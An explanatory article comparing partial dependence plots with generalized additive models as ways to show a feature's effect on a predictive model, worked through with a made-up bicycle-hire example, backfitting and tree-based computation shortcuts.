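# Partial dependence plots and generalized additive models: two ways to show how a feature affects a model's output

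## Features, predictions and interactions

A partial dependence plot (PDP) and a generalized additive model (GAM) both give curves that show how a predictive model's output changes with one of its inputs, such as a patient's age or the day's temperature. A PDP can be drawn for any existing model, even a "black box" such as a neural network, while a GAM is itself a model made up entirely of such curves. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the GAM in *Generalized Additive Models* as an extension of ordinary statistical regression, and Friedman (2001) introduced the PDP in *Greedy Function Approximation*. Much of the argument over which serves better is about interactions, where the effect of one input changes with the value of another.

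### Features and prediction functions

Models of this sort learn from records, such as a bicycle-hire shop's table with one row per day and columns for the temperature, the type of day and the number of hires. The columns that the model takes as inputs, here the temperature and the type of day, are its features. Training searches for a rule that fits the recorded days. The resulting rule is the prediction function, F(x), which takes a list of feature values, x, and returns a number of hires. Two models can have completely different internals and still have the same prediction function, as long as they return the same output for every input.

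If F had only one feature, we could simply plot it. Two features still fit on a contour plot, as Friedman points out, but a plot doesn't have enough dimensions to show many more, and practical models often have dozens. The usual workaround is an effect curve, which puts one feature on the horizontal axis and shows how the output changes along it. The hard part is deciding what to do about the other features as that one changes, and different methods handle this differently.

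An effect curve is useful only if its horizontal axis means something to the reader, so these methods are used mainly on tabular data. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, compare tabular data to a spreadsheet in which each column is a distinct variable with its own type and scale, and swapping two columns loses no information. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel still shows the same dog, although nearly every pixel has a new value, so a curve for the brightness of one pixel would tell a reader nothing useful. Neither would a curve for the third word of a sentence. Seet and colleagues add that a table has no spatial or sequential order for a neural network to exploit, which they think is why models that treat each feature separately remain competitive on tabular data. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing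 Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, warn that even with tabular data, a model with hundreds of features needs hundreds of plots, which are too many for a reader to follow.

### Two models of bicycle hires

A made-up example is enough to show most of what can go wrong. A small shop forecasts its daily hires from two features. The temperature, x1, is -1 on a cold day, 0 on a mild day and 1 on a hot day, and the three are equally common. The type of day, x2, is -1 on a working day and 1 on a holiday, also equally common (a generous shop, but it keeps the arithmetic easy). The two features are independent, so a hot day is no likelier to be a holiday than a cold one. Here are two possible prediction functions:

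Model A: F(x) = 10 + 2x1 + 3x2

Model B: F(x) = 10 + 2x1 + 3x2 + 4x1x2

With so few combinations, a table can hold everything that either model will ever predict.

| Predicted hires | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, working day | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Model A, holiday | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Model B, working day | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Model B, holiday | 7 | 13 | 19 |

In model A, each step up in temperature adds 2 hires, whatever the day. The two rows give the same curve at different heights, so a single curve fully describes the effect of temperature.

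In model B, each step up in temperature reduces hires by 2 on a working day and increases them by 6 on a holiday, perhaps because commuters dislike arriving sweaty while day-trippers like the sun. The model therefore has two temperature curves, which slope in opposite directions. Any single "effect of temperature" in model B is either the effect for one type of day or some blend of the two.

Model B has an interaction. Under the standard definition, given in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), a function has an interaction between two features if changing one feature changes the function's value by an amount that depends on the other. A function with no interactions is additive, meaning it is a constant plus a function of x1 alone, plus a function of x2 alone, and so on for each feature. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*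 (2024) makes the same distinction and calls any function that is not such a sum an interaction. An additive function need not be linear. If the temperature curve climbed to 25 degrees and then fell, or jumped in steps, the function would still be as additive as model A.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the general form of a simple arithmetic test for interactions. The test uses two values of each feature, which give four cells of the table. The result is the sum of the cell where both features are high and the cell where both are low, minus the other two cells. With cold and hot as the temperatures, this is 15 + 5 - 9 - 11 = 0 for model A and 19 + 9 - 5 - 7 = 16 for model B. In an additive function, the constant and both curves cancel out, so the result is zero for every choice of values, and a single non-zero result proves an interaction. Dividing model B's 16 by the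 product of the two step sizes (2 × 2) gives 4, the coefficient of x1x2 in its formula.

For numeric features and a smooth function, the same test becomes a derivative. Friedman and Popescu's condition for an interaction is

E[(∂²F / ∂x1∂x2)²] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The inner part measures how fast the slope in x1 changes as x2 changes, and the squaring stops positive and negative regions from cancelling. Their definition extends to three features or more. If model B's pattern held at one branch of the shop and not at another, then temperature, type of day and branch would have a three-feature interaction, and no chart of any two of them would show all of it.

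Whether a function is additive or has interactions depends on the scale of its output. In model A, a holiday always adds 6 hires, but it multiplies hires by 2.2 on a cold day (from 5 to 11) and by only about 1.7 on a hot one (from 9 to 15). Model A is therefore additive in hires but has an interaction in the logarithm of hires. A GAM can add up its curves on a transformed scale, and the transformation is called the link function. For a yes-or-no outcome, Hastie and Tibshirani use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".

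Some real data contain strong interactions between features, and some are nearly additive. Herbinger and colleagues plot a model's predictions of bicycle rentals against the hour of the day, and the curves for working days and non-working days have different shapes, which the single averaged curve hides. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the rest of their chemistry and found a strong interaction between gallium and zirconium. The prediction barely changed with either element when the other was at its lowest, and changed more as the other rose. In the same paper he predicted income from 13 other answers in 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers, and an additive model did about as well as models that allowed interactions.

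### Two ways to get one curve per feature

*Introduction to Feature Effects*, a set of teaching slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, uses another bicycle-hire model to explain the difficulty. If the effect of temperature is linear and there are no interactions, one number describes it. A nonlinear effect needs a curve, and one that also varies with the season needs several curves.

There are two ways to show one curve per feature. The first is to train whatever model predicts best and summarize it afterwards, as a PDP does by averaging the model's predictions over the other features' values in the data. The second is to restrict the model to additive functions before training, as a GAM does, so that the curves it learns make up the whole model. *InterpretML*, which describes a software library that supports both approaches, calls models that a person can read directly "glassbox" and methods that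 explain any model from outside "blackbox".

Caruana (2020), in slides for a tutorial on the library, recommends explaining a model from outside if you have no access to the training data, were given a finished model, need a particular kind of model for the job, or want to understand a long pipeline from end to end. If you have the data and are training the model yourself, he recommends training a readable one, mainly because its explanation is exact, while an explanation from outside is approximate. The same claim appears on the library's GitHub page about its flagship model, the explainable boosting machine, a modern relative of the GAM. Both statements come from people promoting a tool, but the claim is correct if "exact" is understood narrowly.

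In the narrow sense, an explanation is exact if the model's output can be computed from it without error. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how close an explanation comes to this. They read each feature's curve at that feature's value, add up the readings, and compare the total with the model's prediction on rows that the explanation never used. They fit only an overall level. The score is R², which is 1 when the sum reproduces every prediction and drops as the errors grow.

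For model A, a constant of 10, a temperature curve with the values -2, 0 and 2, and a day curve with the values -3 and 3 reproduce all six cells. No pair of curves can do this for model B, because any sum of a constant, a temperature curve and a day curve gives zero on the four-cell test, and model B gives 16.

If a trained model happens to be additive, like model A, a PDP for each feature recovers the model's curves completely, up to a constant. So *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) slightly overstates the point when, in its survey of the field, it describes explanations made after training as approximations by nature. However, nothing in the training of an unrestricted model makes it additive.

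An exact explanation is also easy to produce if it can be any length. The table above explains model B exactly and is easy to read, but a table for ten features with three values each would have 59,049 cells. An additive function of those ten features takes only 21 numbers, a constant and two for each feature. People want GAMs for explanations that are both exact and short enough to read.

The trade-off is that additive models are less expressive, meaning they can represent a narrower range of functions. An unrestricted model can match any six numbers in the six cells of the hire table. An additive model has only four numbers to choose (a constant, two for temperature, and one for the type of day), and these determine all six cells. It can represent model A but not model B. Seet and colleagues assert that most real functions of several variables are not sums of one-feature functions. That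 is probably true if the sum has to match perfectly, but an inexact sum can still be close enough in practice. In the same paper, they say that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small tables.

Exactness is a property of an explanation, while expressiveness is a property of a kind of model, so the two camps can end up arguing about different things. Model B can represent the opposite slopes, but its one-feature PDPs describe it inexactly. A GAM trained on the same shop's records has curves that describe it exactly, but it cannot represent those slopes.

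### The model, its forecasts and the world

Suppose that hires at the shop follow model B, but the shop uses model A. Model A's temperature curve rises, and it shows exactly what the model computes. That exactness doesn't establish that the model predicts well or that the curve describes the shop's customers. On a hot working day, model A forecasts 9 hires and the shop gets 5, because warm weather brings in customers on holidays but keeps them away on working days.

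Selbæk and Hammer separate the first two by scoring each explanation against both the model's output and the real outcome. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) does something similar for effect curves such as PDPs, which it treats as estimates of a true underlying effect. Part of a curve's error comes from the model, which may have learned the wrong function, and part comes from estimating the curve on a limited number of rows. Averaging over more rows can reduce the estimation error but not the model's error.

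Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the real relationship. This can happen because, when features are strongly correlated, an interaction between several of them can approximate the nonlinear effect of one.

In practice, people move from claims about the model to claims about the world without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines how this happens in business research. A statement that the *predicted* outcome rises with a feature becomes a statement that the outcome itself does, typically with no sign of the change in the text. The same thing happens with models restricted in advance to be additive. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, complain that papers on these models often present the learned curves as facts about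 the real world, although quite different sets of curves can predict equally well.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that changing one feature in a model and observing the change in its prediction measures an association. This indicates a cause only under certain conditions, which unrecorded features can violate. Suppose the shop stays open later in warm weather, but its table has no column for opening hours. The temperature curve rises, the forecasts are good, and the records do show more hires on warm days. But some of those extra hires come from the longer hours, so they will not occur if the owner closes early on a hot afternoon.

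## The case for partial dependence plots: average the predictions of any model

A PDP shows what a model would predict on average if every row of the data had the same value for one feature and kept its own values for the others. Drawing one requires only some rows of data and the ability to run the model on them.

### The definition and the recipe

Friedman splits the features into the one of interest, xj, and the rest, written here as r. The partial dependence of the prediction function F on xj, at a value v, is

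PD(v) = E[F(v, r)],

where E is the average over the distribution of r in the whole population, whatever value of xj each member really has. Nobody has the whole population, so in practice the average runs over the n rows at hand:

PD(v) ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(v, rᵢ),

where rᵢ stands for the other features of row i. The definition also works for two features at once, which gives a surface instead of a curve. Friedman used such a surface to find the interaction between gallium and zirconium in his garnets.

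Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, an article about a plotting package for the statistical language R, sets out the calculation for one feature:

1. Pick a value of the feature, such as "cold".
2. Copy the data and write that value into the feature's column in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and average its predictions.
4. Do the same for each of the other values, and plot the averages.

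With every day set to cold, model B, the bicycle-hire model with the interaction, predicts 9 hires for working days and 7 for holidays. Half of the days are of each type, so the average is 8. With every day set to mild, the predictions are 7 and 13, which average 10, and with every day set to hot, they are 5 and 19, which average 12. The PDP for temperature is therefore 8, 10, 12, a straight line that rises by 2 hires per step. Model A, which has no interaction, gives the same three averages.

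Holding the other features at typical values instead of averaging takes less computation. Greenwell describes an R package, plotmo, that does this by default, fixing each numeric feature at its median and each categorical one at the first category on its list. Its author calls the result "a poor man's partial dependence plot". For an additive model, the curve has the same shape as the PDP. For model B, the curve, unlike the PDP, would depend on the order of the shop's list of day types. It would fall (9, 7, 5) if the list began with "working day" and rise steeply (7, 13, 19) if it began with "holiday".

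Friedman also considered averaging only over the rows that actually have the given feature value, but decided against it. To see why, suppose the shop has only cold and hot days, in equal numbers, and that four in five cold days are working days while four in five hot days are holidays. Model A predicts an average of 6.2 hires on the cold days (four-fifths at 5 and one-fifth at 11) and 13.8 on the hot days. This is a rise of 7.6, but going from cold to hot adds only 4 in model A. The other 3.6 comes from holidays being more common on hot days. The PDP gives 8 and 12, a rise of 4, because it uses the same mix of working days and holidays at both temperatures. This mix gives cold holidays and hot working days more weight than they have in reality, which causes problems when some combinations rarely occur.

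### Three approximations

The plot that a reader sees differs from the model in three ways, and each has a different remedy, or none.

The first is that the average covers a limited number of rows instead of the whole population. Suppose the shop's owner averages over just four days, three of them holidays. For model B the PDP becomes 7.5, 11.5, 15.5, so its slope is 4 hires per step instead of 2. One in four samples of four days has exactly that split. One in sixteen consists entirely of working days, and then the curve slopes downwards. For model A, the sample with three holidays raises the whole curve by 1.5 hires, to 9.5, 11.5, 13.5, but the slope is still 2.

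The second approximation is the grid of values along the horizontal axis. In Greenwell's example, a data set of house prices in 506 districts of Boston, the average number of rooms takes 446 different values. Computing the PDP at every one would mean 446 runs through the data, so he recommends a coarser grid, which usually gives a very similar picture. But a coarse grid can miss a narrow peak. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the example of a model of television audiences with a sharp peak at lunchtime, which a plot at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss. Even a thousand grid points could miss the spike in the paper's other example, a fraud model that assigns a higher risk to people who leave the salary box at its default of 60,000.

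For models made of decision trees, Wettenstein and colleagues remove the problem. A decision tree predicts by comparing features with thresholds, such as whether the amount is above 50, so its output can change only where a feature crosses a threshold. Evaluating the PDP once for each threshold gives the complete curve. In a data set of card payments, 66 such points reproduced every step in the curve for the payment amount, while 100 evenly spaced points put some of the steps in the wrong place.

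The third approximation is the averaging. Each row has its own curve, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the PDP is the average of these curves. In model B, the ICE curves fall for working days and rise for holidays. More rows and a finer grid would only make the average of the two more precise.

### When the average loses nothing

If a feature has no interactions in the model, its PDP is exact, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that the model is a function of xj alone plus a function of everything else:

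F(x) = g(xj) + h(r).

Setting xj to v in every row and averaging gives

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ [g(v) + h(rᵢ)] = g(v) + (1/n) × Σ h(rᵢ).

The last term doesn't contain v, so it is the same at every point of the curve. The PDP is therefore g, the feature's own term in the model, plus a constant.

The proof holds for any number of rows, even one, and for any choice of rows, which is why the lopsided sample of four days did not change model A's slope. It also holds when the features are correlated. The other features can interact among themselves in any way, because h includes those interactions.

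Friedman, for example, modeled the income of shopping-mall customers from survey data. He built one version of the model from trees that each split only once. A sum of such trees is additive, so the PDPs are the model's own curves. The curve for age rises to a peak at 45 to 54 and then falls.

Friedman gives a second case, in which the feature's term multiplies the rest of the model, so F(x) = g(xj) × h(r). The same steps give a PDP of g(v) times the average of h. The curve then has the right shape up to a constant factor, so it should be read in percentages. A third model of the bicycle shop might predict 4, 5 and 6 hires on cold, mild and hot working days, and three times as many on holidays. Its PDP is again 8, 10, 12. Going from mild to hot raises the curve by 20%, which is correct for both types of day. The absolute rise is 2 hires in the plot, but 1 on a working day and 3 on a holiday.

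He says that in both cases the PDP completely describes how the function varies with the feature. In the multiplicative case, this is true only if the average of h is not zero, a condition he doesn't state. For example, a model consisting only of model B's last term, 4x1x2, is multiplicative, but x2 averages zero over working days and holidays. The PDP for temperature is therefore a flat line at zero, although temperature affects the prediction every day.

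### How large the errors are

Besides the error from averaging over a limited number of rows, a PDP inherits the errors of the model. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (March 2026) splits each of these two parts into a bias and a variance. Imagine repeating the entire exercise many times, with new training data, a newly trained model and new rows to average over. At any point on the curve, the average squared error, measured against the PDP of the real relationship, is

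(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

Model bias is the systematic error of the trained models, averaged over the other features. If a type of model tends to predict too few hires on hot days, its PDP will be too low at high temperatures. Estimation bias is a systematic gap between the average over the rows and the trained model's exact PDP. It is zero if the rows are new to the model, but may not be if they are the training rows, because the model was fitted to them. Model variance is how much the exact PDP varies from one trained model to the next, and it cannot exceed the average variance of the models' predictions. Estimation variance comes from the random choice of rows, as in the sample with three holidays.

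For a given model, the estimation variance has a simple formula:

(1/n) × Var[F(v, r)],

where Var is the variance of the predictions across rows when they all have the value v. It falls as 1/n, so a hundred times as many rows cut the typical error to a tenth. On hot days model B predicts 5 or 19, which is 7 either side of the average, so the variance is 49/n.

Much of that is uncertainty about the height of the curve, which readers seldom care about. They can remove it by centring the curve, which means subtracting its average height. The remaining uncertainty depends only on interactions. For model B, centring reduces the variance to 16/n on hot and cold days, so the typical error is 2 hires with four rows and 0.2 with four hundred. For model A, centring reduces the variance to zero with any number of rows.

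The paper checks this on a standard test function, known as Friedman1:

10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 - ½)² + 10x4 + 5x5.

The features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature x1 interacts with x2, and x4 has no interactions. The experiment uses no trained model, so the choice of rows is the only source of error. It covers 50 sample sizes, from ten rows to a million, with 50 repetitions each. The squared error of the centred PDP for x1 fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows, and the error for x4 was negligible at every sample size.

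For trained models, the choice of rows to average over is a minor problem. In one of the paper's simulations, the researchers trained boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) on 1,000 rows of Friedman1 data and averaged their predictions over 250 new rows. The PDP for x1 had a variance of 0.028, and only about 0.004 of that came from the choice of rows. The rest came from differences between trained models.

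Bias can be far larger than either. In a simulation with another function, x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, boosted trees had a squared error of 0.30. Almost all of this was bias, since the variance was only 0.012. A model made of smooth curves and surfaces, which suits that function much better, had an error of 0.009 on the same task. Finding a better model is usually a more useful first step toward a better PDP than averaging over more rows.

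These simulations also bear on a dispute about whether to average over the training rows or over rows the model has never seen. In theory, using the training rows can bias the curve, but in the simulations this bias was negligible, even for models that the researchers had deliberately overfitted. The training rows usually gave a slightly better curve because there were more of them. All three simulated data sets had only a handful of features, so the result may not hold for data with hundreds.

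### Shortcuts for tree models

Running a model on dozens of altered copies of a large data set is slow. For decision trees, Friedman proposed a shortcut that uses only the tree and a record of how many training rows went each way at each question. To find the PDP's value for "hot", the method starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a question about temperature, it follows the branch for hot days. At a question about any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the share of training rows that took that branch. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a predicted number. The PDP's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

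Friedman presents this shortcut as a way to evaluate the PDP, but it doesn't always equal the average over the data. In the shop example, where hot days are mostly holidays, model A can be written as a tree that splits first on temperature and then on type of day. On the hot branch, four in five training rows are holidays, so the shortcut gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 15 = 13.8. On the cold branch it gives 6.2. These are the misleading numbers that Friedman's definition was meant to avoid. If the same model is written as a tree that splits on type of day first, half of all rows go each way, and the shortcut gives the correct 8 and 12. The two trees make identical predictions for every day, yet one appears to have nearly twice the temperature effect of the other. Model A is additive, so the example also shows that the exactness proof doesn't apply to the shortcut.

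In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove that a popular explanation method that relies on the same approximation can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions. They also prove that when features are correlated, the error can persist however much data there is. They trained boosted trees on 96 public data sets and used partial dependence to score the importance of individual features and interactions. In 33 of the data sets, at least one of the leading scores from the approximation differed by more than 30% from the score based on all the training rows.

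In census data on income, the exact calculation gave a slightly positive interaction between age and family role for husbands of prime working age, and one that was close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The shortcut gave zero for both, as if age had the same effect on a husband's income as on a wife's.

An exact calculation can be nearly as fast. A leaf's prediction contributes to the PDP at "hot" only if hot days can reach that leaf, and its correct weight is the share of *all* rows whose other features meet the leaf's conditions. In the example, the leaf for hot holidays should have a weight of one half, because half of all days are holidays. The shortcut gives it four fifths because it counts only hot days. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, computes these shares once and reuses them for every point on the curve, so the work grows with the number of rows plus the number of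 points rather than their product.

Wettenstein and colleagues have since developed an even faster algorithm. They tested it on a model of 100 trees and a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, computing PDPs for all the features with five points per curve. The exact method in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, took 58.5 minutes, FastPD took 99 seconds, and their own algorithm took 14.5 seconds. At 100 points per curve, they estimate that scikit-learn's exact method would take 19 hours, while the other two times barely change. These are the developers' own benchmarks, but the gaps are too large to be explained by a favorable choice of test. Scikit-learn also offers Friedman's shortcut, which took 3.3 seconds for five points. Saving 11 seconds seems a poor reason to use it, because its curves can depend on the order of a tree's splits.

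All of this applies only to trees. A neural network still has to be run on all the altered copies, or the average taken over a smaller sample of rows. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether 100 rows give much the same result as 200. In their tests, samples of 100 rows led to discrepancies above 30% in 9 of the 96 data sets, and samples of 50 rows did so in 18.

### Why an incomplete summary can be worth having

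Defenders of partial dependence plots first argue that the method works with any model. Greenwell's package handles linear regressions, single trees, random forests (averages of many trees) and many other kinds of model, all with the same formula.

An analyst can therefore choose a model solely for how well it predicts. In the 1978 study that Greenwell's Boston data come from, researchers worked out a price formula by hand, trying different transformations of each feature, and reached an R² of 0.81. A random forest with default settings reached 0.89 on districts that its trees had not been trained on. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the formula predicts the logarithm of the price and the forest predicts the price itself. But the forest took seconds to fit, and PDPs recover some of the insight that analysts used to get from reading the formula.

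A non-additive model can be much more accurate when interactions are strong. On Friedman's garnet data, an additive model's average error was 57% of the error from the best constant guess, compared with 43% for a model built from six-leaf trees. The additive model's curves would show each feature's effect on its predictions exactly, but those predictions would be noticeably less accurate.

Friedman wrote that a collection of partial dependence plots can seldom give a comprehensive picture of a model, but often yields "helpful clues", especially when most of the interactions involve only a few features at a time. He tried the plots on an artificial function of ten features and concluded that anyone using them was unlikely to recover its full form. His aim was an understandable description of some important aspects of the function.

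Critics reply that an incomplete explanation isn't good enough for high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for such decisions. She said explanations of these models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers a version of this charge that he calls the rationalization objection. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model to approximate the first. The objection is that the second model works differently and sometimes gives different outputs, so it provides a rationalization of the first model's decision rather than a real explanation. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely use idealized models, which deliberately misrepresent their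 subject, and that philosophers of science broadly agree such models can provide real understanding. If so, an explanation can be useful even if the second model is not perfectly accurate and works differently from the first.

His main example is LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a black box's behaviour around one case. PDPs are in a somewhat stronger position because they involve no second model. Every point on a PDP is an average of the original model's outputs, so it is true that "set every day to hot and model B predicts 12 hires on average". A reader would be wrong only in taking this to mean that model B predicts about 12 hires on any given hot day.

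The defence still needs some way to tell good idealizations from bad ones. *SIDEs* (2024) addresses this problem by contrasting two cases. The ideal gas law is false of every real gas, yet physicists readily use it. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads stopped after 5 kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time, but it shifted too much blame from motorways to farms, and the simplification later had to be dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the second.

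The PDP of model B can resemble either case, depending on its use. An owner who wants to know whether a hot month will bring more hires than a cold one can rely on it, as long as half of the days are holidays. An owner who uses it to staff a hot working day will expect more customers than on a cold working day but get fewer. This mistake always affects working days, much as the nitrogen model's mistake always affected farmers. As a precaution, Friedman suggested drawing the curves of a few randomly chosen rows next to the average. For model B, the curves for one working day and one holiday would be enough to show that the average describes neither.

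## The case for generalized additive models: build the model from the curves

A GAM uses the same temperature curve for every day, whether it is a working day or a holiday, so averaging can't hide a difference between their curves. Supporters of GAMs accept this restriction in return for curves they can read, check and change.

### The form of the model

A GAM with p features has the form

g(E[Y]) = s0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2) + ... + sp(xp).

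Y is the outcome, such as the number of hires, and E[Y] is its predicted average for a row with the given feature values. Each sj is a shape function, the curve the model learns for one feature, and s0 is a constant. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. If g leaves the prediction unchanged, model A is a GAM with the constant 10 and the curves 2x1 and 3x2. Ordinary linear regression requires every curve to be a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani dropped that requirement and fitted the shapes to the data.

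The formula alone doesn't determine the height of each curve. We could raise the temperature curve by 3 and lower the constant by 3, and every prediction would stay the same. Two analysts with identical models could therefore publish different curves. To prevent this, the fitting procedure subtracts each curve's average height over the training rows and adds it to the constant. A height of zero then means that the feature contributes its average amount, not that it has no effect.

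Hastie and Tibshirani's main reason for adding up separate curves was a shortage of data. To estimate hires on a mild holiday without assuming a formula, we could average the hires on similar days, but with many features there are hardly any similar days. If one feature is spread evenly over its range, a neighbourhood that holds a tenth of the rows covers 10% of that range. With ten such features, all independent, it must cover 79% of each feature's range, so most of its rows aren't similar to the day we want to estimate.

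### Smoothing and backfitting

The basic tool for fitting a GAM is a smoother, a procedure that turns a scatter of points into a curve. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) describes several. The simplest is the running mean, which replaces each point with the average of its neighbourhood. If five days at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees had 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hires, averaging each day with its immediate neighbours would give 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The first and last values are wrong because those days have neighbours on only one side. Fitting a short straight line in each neighbourhood fixes this.

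Another common choice, the cubic smoothing spline, is the curve s that minimizes

Σ (yᵢ - s(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ s''(t)² dt.

The first part penalizes distance from the points and the second penalizes bending. When λ is zero, the curve passes through every point (if no two share an x value), and as λ grows it approaches a straight line. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, leaving out each point in turn and checking how well a curve fitted to the others predicts it.

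Smoothing the outcome against each feature separately gives the wrong curves if the features are correlated. Backfitting solves this by smoothing partial residuals, which are the outcome minus the constant and the current curves of all the other features.

In the earlier example where hot days are mostly holidays and hires follow model A, ten days might consist of four cold working days (5 hires each), one cold holiday (11), one hot working day (9) and four hot holidays (15 each). The average, 10, becomes the constant, and both curves start at zero. Since each feature has only two values, the smoother just takes the average for each value.

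1. **Temperature, first pass.** The partial residuals are hires minus 10. On cold days they are -5 four times and 1 once, which average -3.8. On hot days the average is 3.8.
2. **Type of day, first pass.** Now subtract the new temperature curve as well. The four cold working days have a partial residual of 5 - 10 + 3.8 = -1.2, and the hot one has 9 - 10 - 3.8 = -4.8. They average -1.92, and holidays average 1.92.
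3. **Temperature, second pass.** Subtract the constant and the day curve. The cold days now average -2.65 and the hot days 2.65.
4. **Type of day, second pass.** Working days average -2.61 and holidays 2.61.

| | Temperature (cold, hot) | Type of day (working, holiday) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | -3.8, 3.8 | -1.92, 1.92 |
| Pass 2 | -2.65, 2.65 | -2.61, 2.61 |
| Pass 3 | -2.23, 2.23 | -2.86, 2.86 |
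| Limit | -2, 2 | -3, 3 |

The first pass still gives the misleading temperature effect of 7.6 hires. Each further pass moves more of the holiday effect to its own curve, and the temperature effect settles at the correct value of 4.

Buja and colleagues show that backfitting is a version of the Gauss-Seidel method, an old technique for solving a set of equations by updating one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. They prove that backfitting always converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic smoothing splines. The solution may not be unique, though, if some features are so closely related that one curve can replace another.

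### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose the shop's owner records only whether the shop ran out of bicycles each day. It ran out on eight of ten hot days and two of ten cold ones. The model should give hot days a probability of 0.8, or log-odds of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But backfitting needs a finite number for each day, and the log-odds of a single yes or no are plus or minus infinity.

Hastie and Tibshirani's method, local scoring, replaces each outcome with an adjusted one:

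z = η + (y - p) / (p(1 - p)).

Here y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, η is the model's current log-odds for that day, and p is the corresponding probability. The method fits an additive model to the z values by backfitting, giving each day a weight of p(1 - p). It then recalculates η, p and z from the new curves and repeats until the fit stops improving.

The shop ran out on half of all days, so the model starts with p = 0.5 and η = 0 everywhere. z is therefore 2 for a yes and -2 for a no, and its average on hot days is 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. In the second round, z on a hot day is 2.50 for a yes and -3.12 for a no. The hot-day average rises to 1.38, a probability of about 0.80.

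Hastie and Tibshirani tried the method on 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital, with five-year survival as the outcome. The features were age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. Other statisticians had studied plots to work out a formula for the same data, with a cubic curve for age, a logarithm for the number of nodes, and a product of age and year. Local scoring produced very similar curves for the three features without anyone proposing their shapes. But the additive model did not contain the product of age and year, and the formula fitted slightly better.

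### Boosted trees and neural networks

Newer GAMs often learn their curves with boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe the procedure for a yes-or-no outcome. The model starts as a constant, the log-odds of "yes" in the training data. The procedure then fits a decision tree with at most three leaves to the model's remaining errors, using only the first feature, and adds 1% of the tree's output to the model. It does the same with the second feature, and so on through all the features, for up to 5,000 rounds. Each feature's shape function is the sum of all the trees that use that feature.

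The tiny steps make the order of the features matter less. In the ten-day example, backfitting at first attributed much of the holiday effect to temperature because temperature came first. A boosted model would attribute only a small part of that to temperature before fitting type of day.

Trees divide a feature's range into intervals, so their curves have steps. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives this as a reason to prefer trees for medical data, where risk can jump at a threshold that doctors use to decide on treatment. Splines and neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) still lists neural networks among the ways to learn shape functions. The usual design gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. Each network has one input and one output, so a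 simple plot shows everything it does, however complicated it is inside.

### Reading a prediction from the curves

A GAM makes a prediction by evaluating each curve at the row's value for that feature, adding the results to the constant, and applying the inverse link function to this total to return to the original scale. If the total is in log-odds, the inverse is p = 1/(1 + e^(-total)). The curves are already part of the model, so drawing them doesn't require altered copies of the data or averaging.

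*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives curves for the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model also has a few terms for pairs of features, which we leave aside for now. Its baseline is about -2.2 in log-odds, a probability of 10%. Being 40 years old contributes about -0.27, being 86 contributes 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all the other terms cancel out, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a total of -2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = -0.85, a probability of 30%.

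| Predicted risk of death | Without the fever | With the fever |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40 | 8% | 19% |
| Age 86 | 14% | 30% |

The fever adds 1 to both patients' log-odds, but it raises the younger patient's risk by 11 percentage points and the older patient's by 16. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises a probability of 0.90 only to 0.96, since probabilities can't go above 1.

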